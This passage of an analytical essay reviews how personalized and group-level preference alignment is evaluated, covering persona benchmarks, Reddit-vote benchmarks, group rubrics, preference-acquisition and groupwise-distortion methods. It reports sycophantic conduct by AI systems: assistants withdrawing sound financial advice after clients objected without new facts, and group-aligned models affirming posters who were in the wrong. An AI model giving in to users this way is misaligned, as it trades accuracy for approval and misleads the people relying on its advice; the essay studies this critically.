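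None of these models played a persona, and the languages may have made the task harder than it would be in English. Still, judging which answer a novice would prefer is much closer to judging a subjective quality than to checking whether an answer numbers its steps. Models are therefore probably better at applying a preference rubric than at deciding whether it suits the group, and GPA relies on GPT-4o for the second, harder task.

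Mukherjee and colleagues also warn against comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings while comparing individual people with one another. An average is less noisy, so it is easier to match. On task quality, this mistake alone would raise the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human level.

### Benchmarks with invented users

A benchmark that specifies the right answers in advance doesn't need a persona-playing judge. What a high score means depends on how those answers were chosen.

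Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built *PERSONA*, one of the first large persona benchmarks. They sampled census records to create 1,586 synthetic Americans, and GPT-4 added details such as lifestyle and personality. For each question, taken from PRISM, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer without seeing the persona and then rewrote it to suit the persona. They assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer, and GPT-4, playing the persona, agreed 96 per cent of the time.

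That figure shows little more than GPT-4's consistency, because GPT-4 had written the answers to fit the same descriptions. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas and answer ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with them mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa. But the participants were also guessing what someone else, such as a retired farmer, would prefer, so the agreement shows that people and models have similar ideas about these personas, and they could both be wrong.

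PERSONA can still test whether a model uses a description. Without the persona, models produced a suitably personalized answer only about 5 per cent of the time, according to a critic model. Models did best when they first summarized the parts of the persona relevant to the question.

PersonaMem (2025) is a harder test because the model has to work out the preferences for itself. It receives a long history of conversations with a simulated user whose tastes change, then chooses the reply that fits the user's current profile. The strongest models of early 2025 answered about half of the questions correctly. The answer key is reliable in a way that GPA's judge is not, because the benchmark specifies what the user likes. However, it tests whether a model can find and update facts deliberately placed in the history, whereas real users don't place facts in their conversations for a model to find.

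*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) replaced fixed histories with live conversations. It has 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. A model plays the user, following a card that lists the user's traits and needs. The assistant never receives the card, so it has to learn the needs from what the user writes.

Another model then marks each need as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0), and the conversation's score is the average. The average leaves out needs that the user never expressed or that the assistant had no chance to address. Deng and colleagues score success at the task separately, so good style can't make up for a wrong answer.

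Scoring needs separately from task performance proved useful. In coding, 43.8 per cent of the conversations that ended with a working program left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. GPT-6 Astra ranked first among 20 models for meeting needs, with 91.3 out of 100, and third for task performance. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first for task performance and fifth for meeting needs.

Some kinds of user were much harder to satisfy than others, as these average needs scores show.

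| Domain | Easier user | Score | Harder user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Wants detailed comparisons | 97.7 | Wants a brief recommendation, then time to respond | 63.9 |
| Mathematics | Wants a demonstration | 86.6 | Wants a hint first | 75.3 |
| Customer service | Frustrated by a refusal | 87.1 | Doubts their own memory and wants a fact checked | 37.1 |

In travel and mathematics, assistants had more trouble holding back than helping. A criterion such as "leaves the last step to the student" may therefore be more useful in a rubric than "shows a worked example", which a model is likely to do anyway.

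Meeting a user's expressed needs can also make the advice worse. In one finance task, the client objected to a sound recommendation without offering any new facts. Astra withdrew it and received full marks for all three needs, but its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4. After the objection, the models tested withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had initially matched the expert rubric. A rubric drawn from satisfied reactions could teach a model to give in the same way, because clients are more likely to thank it when they get their way.

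GPT-6 Luna did most of the grading, and GPT models took the top four places for needs, with Luna in fourth. Models tend to favour their own family's writing, so another company's model should regrade at least part of the results. In five domains, Deng and colleagues also checked whether the simulated users followed their cards, and on average 95.7 per cent of conversations passed. As they point out, a simulated user can follow its card without behaving like a person, and the scores don't measure satisfaction reported by people.

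### Benchmarks with real reactions

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses Reddit votes instead of invented preferences. It contains 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities. For each item, a model receives a profile of a community, a post and about four comments, and has to pick the comment that the community's members liked best, as measured by their votes.

Reddit shows only a comment's net score, upvotes U minus downvotes D. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate the hidden votes from the net score and from r, the share of upvotes that the whole post received. They then estimate the comment's own share of upvotes as

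(rk + U) / (k + U + D),

where k sets how far the estimate leans towards r. To get the community's preferences, they compare the expected upvotes, rk + U, across the comments.

This can't fully solve the problem, so the answer key is still a rough record of what a community liked. Two comments under the same post share the same r, so they get the same estimate if their net scores are equal, even if one was popular and the other divisive. Votes also depend on timing, since early comments have more readers.

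The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, picked the right comment 40.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o got 38.6 per cent. These models are well out of date, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy was lower for small communities than for large ones, so a judge that plays a persona may be least reliable for the minorities that pluralistic alignment is meant to serve.

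Models did better with raw conversations from a community than with a written summary of its values, and they did worst with only its basic description. This supports the idea behind GPA that a group's conversations contain information its name does not. It also suggests that a model loses some of this information when it condenses the conversations, as it does when writing a rubric.

In another task, models had to name the community from a post, some comments and the distribution of votes. GPT-4o was right 84.3 per cent of the time and kept 92 per cent of that accuracy without the votes. It recognized communities by their subjects and language rather than their preferences. GPA's judge could take the same shortcut, recognizing an answer as "the novice one" without knowing whether novices like it.

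Palate has far fewer people but much more data on each. Five volunteers chatted with role-playing characters and rated the replies as they went, producing 5,133 rated turns. For each volunteer, a model compared high-rated and low-rated replies in similar situations and wrote a rubric with rules, conditions and counterexamples. The instructions ruled out criteria based on length.

The developers tested the rubrics on pairs of replies that the user had rated differently, taken from new sessions. They checked how often a judge with the rubric ranked the two replies in the same order as the user. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The judge also saw the user's next message, except for the results in the middle column.

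| User | Personal rubric | Personal rubric, next message hidden | General rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 54.4% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 65.8% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 49.4% | 42.7% |
| Average | 61.3% | 55.1% | 50.7% |

Results varied widely between users, which the average doesn't show. The personal rubrics worked well for users 3 and 4 but barely beat guessing for the other three. For user 2, the general rubric did slightly better than the personal one. Showing the judge the user's next message helped for every user, which fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that users' reactions contain information judges otherwise miss. Testing user 3's rubric on user 4's sessions would show how personal the successful rubrics are.

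Palate then had simulated versions of the five users talk to 16 chatbots and scored the conversations with the rubrics. No chatbot came first for all five users, but the margins at the top were tiny. For user 1, whose rubric was right only 54 per cent of the time, the top two chatbots scored 4.37 and 4.35 out of 5. The developers acknowledge that they have no rankings from the real users to compare with these results.

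Their reason for using live conversations also applies to GPA. They took five real conversations and rewrote the character's earlier replies to be better or worse. When four chatbots continued these conversations, the better history raised their scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale and the worse one lowered them by 0.13. GPA's judge likewise compares single answers that continue a conversation another assistant began. This comparison is fair to both answers, but it can't show whether a novice who gets numbered steps from the start later asks fewer questions.

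### Testing criteria from real logs

Persona benchmarks are most useful for checking the extraction step because they record what the user wanted. A developer could run GPA's or P-Check's extractor on PersonaChatBench conversations and compare the extracted criteria with the cards. Suppose a card lists four needs, the simulated user expresses two, and the extractor writes five criteria, two of which match the expressed needs. The extractor has found everything it could, but the other three criteria have no basis in the conversation. A test on WildChat could not reveal this because its logs don't record what users wanted.

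The result would probably be too optimistic for real logs. Simulated users have instructions to act on their needs, while many real users leave without saying anything or complain about something other than what bothered them. An extractor's success with simulated users therefore doesn't guarantee success with real ones, though failure makes it unlikely.

A benchmark with invented users can also show whether a model follows criteria without getting worse at the task, but not whether the criteria are true of a real group. It may even penalize criteria that are true. GPA found little sign that experts and novices differ on visual aids. If a benchmark's author assumes that novices love diagrams and writes this on the card, a rubric based on GPA's finding will score lower than a persona prompt that repeats the stereotype. The more surprising a finding from conversation logs is, the more likely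 the benchmark is to penalize it.

These benchmarks also don't measure how common a preference is. Deng and colleagues chose their users to cover interesting differences and make no claim about how many real people resemble each card. PERSONA's demographics follow the US census, but GPT-4 generated the preferences.

Developers can use votes and ratings from real people to test whether criteria are true of a group. For example, a developer could extract a rubric from half of a Reddit community's threads and have a judge use it to predict the votes in the other half. The developer would need to compare this judge with one that knows only the community's name and one that has another community's rubric. If the judge with the community's own rubric predicted the votes better than both, that rubric would contain real information about the group. But it would still describe what people like to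 read from each other on Reddit, which may not be what they want from an assistant when a program fails.

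## Whose preferences a group rubric represents

When a developer adds a rubric for Indian users or novice programmers to a prompt, it applies to everyone with that label, including people who want the opposite. How many people it misrepresents depends on how widely the group shares each preference, and a comparison between groups doesn't measure that.

### Different averages and shared preferences

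Suppose 60 per cent of experts want short answers but only 40 per cent of novices do. An extraction method such as GPA could turn this difference into "keeps answers short" for experts and "explains at length" for novices. Each criterion would then be wrong for 40 per cent of its group.

If the groups are equally large, short answers for everyone would suit half of all users, so the two rubrics are a small improvement. They also change who is badly served. If the assistant used to give everyone long answers, the 40 per cent of experts who liked them no longer get them. Asking each user whether they want short or detailed answers would probably work better.

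The same gap of 20 points can also produce rubrics that are worse than none:

| Experts who want short answers | Novices who want short answers | Users suited by the two rubrics | Users suited by short answers for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

If 90 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of novices want short answers, novices want longer answers than experts on average, but a rubric item for novices such as "explains at length" would suit only 30 per cent of them. GPA could make this mistake because its model compares the groups without counting how many people hold each preference. For example, Mondal and colleagues list an item that Indian users expect explicit appreciation of their contributions and US users put less emphasis on it. Most Indian users may want this, or the share who do may be only slightly higher than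 in the USA.

A good average can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still chooses A half the time overall, which matches the population, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The same can happen within a group, for example if a rubric for novices mixes up what students and retired people want.

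### What the India rubric shows

GPA's rubric for Indian users beat the base model on Indian writing prompts (a 64.5 per cent win rate) but not on US prompts (42.0 per cent) or Chinese ones (39.2 per cent). In a second test, Mondal and colleagues extracted a rubric for each country and tried all three on 50 prompts per country. The table follows their description of the results, in which each figure is the win rate with the given rubric.

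| Prompts from | US rubric | India rubric | China rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 64.1% | 42.3% | 39.5% |
| India | 28.8% | 61.8% | 48.3% |
| China | 41.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% |

On each country's prompts, that country's own rubric did best. The India and China rubrics were close to even on each other's prompts, while the US rubric did very badly on Indian ones. This fits the similarity between the Indian and Chinese items on continuing stories and suggests that the rubrics mainly separate the USA from the other two countries.

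However, the India rubric's result on Chinese prompts was 51.3 per cent in this test and 39.2 per cent in the first. With 50 prompts the margin of error is about 14 points, so chance could explain the gap. It is also unclear what the India rubric was compared with in the first test. Its reported win rates against the base model and the other countries' reported win rates add up to exactly 100 per cent (42.0 and 58.0, 39.2 and 60.8), so the two columns may describe a single comparison.

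None of these figures measures variation within a country. GPT-4o judged which answer suited the group, and 64.5 per cent is a share of comparisons, not of people. The same figure could arise if almost every Indian user liked the rubric's answers on about two thirds of prompts, or if two thirds of users liked them on every prompt and the rest were worse off each time.

Evidence suggests that people within a country differ a lot in their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study in five countries in which participants chose between answers that expressed different values, including a balanced answer and answers at opposite ends of a scale, such as traditional and secular. In every country, preferences clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of ends of two value scales.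 A single rubric for any of these countries would serve many of its people poorly.

A developer could test this with GPA by extracting a rubric from older Indian users and using it to predict younger Indian users' reactions. If the rubric did as badly with these younger users as on US prompts, country would be the wrong way to group people. Repeating the test with a random split of Indian users would show how much of the drop in performance was noise.

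### Users whom the label doesn't fit

If the first test's results are accurate, the right rubric raises the win rate 14.5 points above 50 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it about 9.4 points below. Rubrics would then help on average as long as the classifier was right more than about 40 per cent of the time. But the classifier probably misclassifies the same people repeatedly, such as experienced programmers who type short, careless questions.

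Many users also belong to several groups. Someone can be a novice programmer, an expert in biology and a user in India, and GPA has no rule for combining those groups' rubrics when they conflict. Writing a separate rubric for every combination becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no labels produce 1,024 combinations.

A label can also outweigh what a person asks for. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models let someone's preference override a norm of their country. In one setup, models allowed the preference in 0.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases, depending mostly on the model family. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that one model adapted its values to the country a user named, whatever language the user wrote in, and called this "sycophancy to stated identity". Neither study tested rubrics, but a country rubric could strengthen both tendencies.

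Users who rarely comment on answers have little influence on their group's rubric. Suppose a log contains 100 novices. Ten react to ten answers each, 45 react once, and 45 never react. The ten talkative novices supply 100 of the 145 reactions, or 69 per cent. GPA sorts reactions by group and task, not by user, so it doesn't correct for this imbalance. Keeping only one reaction per user would cut the talkative novices' share to 18 per cent, but the 45 silent ones would still have no influence.

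This selection might even explain the item about appreciation, since people who thank an assistant may also be more likely to enjoy being thanked.

### Side effects of serving a group

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether aligning a model with a group changes how sycophantic the model is. They used US survey answers from 13 groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model turned the survey questions into chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each option. For each group, the preferred reply was the one arguing for that group's most common answer.

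They aligned four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to each group in three ways, which gave 156 versions. The three methods were a one-line persona in the prompt, fine-tuning on preferred replies only, and DPO on pairs of replies. For questions where groups disagreed, the table shows how often each version's answer matched the most common answer in its own group and in another group.

| Method | Matched own group | Matched another group |
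|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO worked best, and every group gained from it, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew on all five dimensions. The increase was statistically clear only for political leaning, gender and marital status. Women gained about three times as much as men from the same amount of training.

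Zhao and colleagues then measured sycophancy in seven ways, using prompts that didn't reveal the user's group. Three measures used 200 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These measured how strongly the model affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged. The other four tested whether the model abandoned correct answers when a user stated a false belief or asked "Are you sure?"

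After DPO, models aligned with Democrats affirmed the Reddit authors more, and models aligned with Republicans affirmed them less. The increase appeared in three of the four underlying models and the decrease in all four. The Democrat-aligned models also gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. Because the measures moved in different directions, averaging all seven hid much of the change. Nine of the 52 DPO versions barely changed on average, even though at least one measure in each shifted by more than a standard deviation.

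This doesn't show that serving a group makes a model more sycophantic overall. When users stated false beliefs, the loss in accuracy depended on the underlying model, and the group had no detectable effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that affirms an author more may also have absorbed the group's views on, say, family duties. They trained each version only once and didn't include randomly formed groups, which would have been a control like GPA's shuffled labels.

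Still, training on a group's opinions changed behaviour that the training data didn't mention. GPA-FT could have similar side effects, though its criteria mostly concern style. The item about explicit appreciation is a more direct risk, because such appreciation is close to flattery.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for predicting individual preferences, most of them reward models, and found a different harm. The comparison used three datasets, two of them with simulated users.

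| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% disagreed with the majority | How often the majority's choice matched each user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Performance differed by up to 36 per cent between methods when users strongly disagreed. Personalizing models that score answers also lowered their results on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent. A developer who used such a model to train an assistant could pass the problem on to it. Mondal and colleagues found no loss of general ability after GPA-FT, but they could have missed a drop in safety because MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the tests they used, don't measure it.

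The last column of the table also shows how well a group rubric that followed the majority would represent individual users. In Personal-LLM, the majority's choice matched one user's only a third of the time, so such a rubric would be wrong for that user about two-thirds of the time. For the Reddit summaries, the majority's choice matched each annotator's more than 80 per cent of the time, so tailoring rubrics to individuals would help much less.

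### Reading and refusing criteria

Defenders of rubrics can reply that most of these methods store preferences in a model's weights, where nobody can read them. A developer who finds "praise the user's contributions" in a rubric can delete it, and a user who sees it can refuse it. Mondal and colleagues make interpretability one of their three principles for building rubrics and argue that it would let developers extend GPA to fields such as law and healthcare, but they don't report a test in which anyone edited a rubric.

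Related work shows that editing can help. Movva and colleagues made a model safer by correcting problems that their readable features revealed, and crowd workers in the LAPS study checked their extracted preferences. But Movva and colleagues were researchers looking for faults, and the crowd workers were paid, so it is much less clear how often ordinary users would open a list of criteria and correct it.

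A developer also can't identify every effect of training on a rubric by reading it, and would have to test the trained model as well. The survey replies in the sycophancy study contained arguments for positions on public questions, but no instructions to affirm people who were in the wrong.

Users can refuse a criterion only if they know about it, and GPA-CT doesn't show users the rules it adds to the prompt. An assistant could display "Answering for a beginner" with a button to change it. If a novice then deletes "numbers the steps", the assistant should stop numbering steps for that person. Whether to delete the criterion for all novices depends on how many agree, so the developer would have to ask them.

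### Choosing whom to ask

Few developers can ask everyone. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to spend a limited number of questions. A model first predicts which of two answers each person would prefer, for many pairs of answers. The developer can then replace some of these predictions with people's real choices. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), picks the questions that would most increase expected welfare. Leaving out a constant, the gain from one question is roughly

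gain = s × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Here s is the expected error in the prediction. WAPA estimates this error by treating the average prediction of several other models as the truth. The weight w is the priority the developer gives the person, and U measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the data already represent them. Ding and colleagues set ε to 0.5. The lower ρ is, the more WAPA favours people the data represent poorly.

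For example, when ρ is −5, a question to someone with a U of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally useful question to someone with a U of 0.9, since (1.4 / 1.2)^6 = 2.5. If the developer doubles the weight of a target group, a question to a member with a U of 0.9 counts twice as much as before, but still less than one to someone outside the group with a U of 0.7. When ρ is 1, U doesn't affect how much a question counts.

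The table shows how accurately the data represented simulated people from Africa, on a scale of 0 to 100. Except in the first row, the developer could ask about 20 per cent of the choices. The target group was a random tenth of the people.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
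| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, target weight doubled, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing questions well helped everyone, and giving the target group priority added another four points for its members with little loss for the others. Ding and colleagues then trained models on the data with DPO. When the target group had priority, asking about 20 per cent of the choices closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap between training on predictions alone and training on all the true labels.

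The developer's priorities mattered much less after training. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the weight and ρ, each score varied by at most 0.13 points for people whose choices were in the training data. The results are good evidence that the developer's choice of questions matters, but weak evidence that the welfare weights change whom the finished assistant serves.

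The test also makes asking people directly look easier than it is, because a simulated person always replies. Some of the novices who never comment on answers would also ignore a direct question. A developer using GPA could still ask a few of them instead of relying only on people who volunteer their reactions.

### A guarantee for every group

Priority for some users doesn't guarantee that any group gets good answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, limit how much each group can lose. They compare the average satisfaction that a group gets from a system with the most it could get from a single fixed mix of answers:

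distortion = best average satisfaction from a fixed mix / average satisfaction from the system.

A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80 per cent of the best average it could get. Some earlier methods are designed to help only the worst-served group, which can leave the next-worst group losing more than necessary. Brodkey and colleagues bound the distortion of every group at once, even when groups overlap.

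The algorithm keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all their groups. During training, a user chooses between two answers, and the choice updates the mix for every group they belong to. One choice from a young coffee expert therefore helps improve the mixes for both young people and experts, and the developer doesn't need separate data for every combination of labels. But for the same precision, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users still requires ten times as many choices overall as one that makes up 10 per cent.

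With enough data, the bound on every group's distortion approaches

(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. The bound is about 1.08 when β is 1, and about 2.07 when β is 4. It may seem odd that more reliable choices give a weaker guarantee, but they hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 members of a group slightly prefer short answers, with a satisfaction of 0.6 against 0.5 for long ones. The other 40 need long answers, which give them 1, while short ones give them 0. If everyone chooses reliably, short answers win by 60 to 40, although average satisfaction would be 0.36 with short answers and 0.70 with long ones. Less reliable choices would reveal the difference, because people with a weak preference would often pick the other answer.

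Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one choice per person. They defined six overlapping groups, including everyone, by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| Random coffee | 1.12 |
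| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
| Standard method for the whole population | 1.28 |

Learning from everyone's pooled choices served the worst-off group worse than handing out coffees at random. People in this test chose perfectly reliably, and the theory gives no guarantee for that case. When β was 4, the group-based algorithm still did better than the standard method, scoring 1.09 against 1.27 (lower is better). The researchers picked the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, so the advantage may be smaller for other groups.

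The guarantee also doesn't protect people who disagree with their own group. Among the experts, 60 per cent want short answers. If each person's satisfaction is 1 when they get the length they want and 0 otherwise, giving every expert short answers produces an average satisfaction of 0.6, and no fixed mix of lengths does better. The group's distortion is therefore 1, a perfect score, although 40 per cent of its members never get the length they want.
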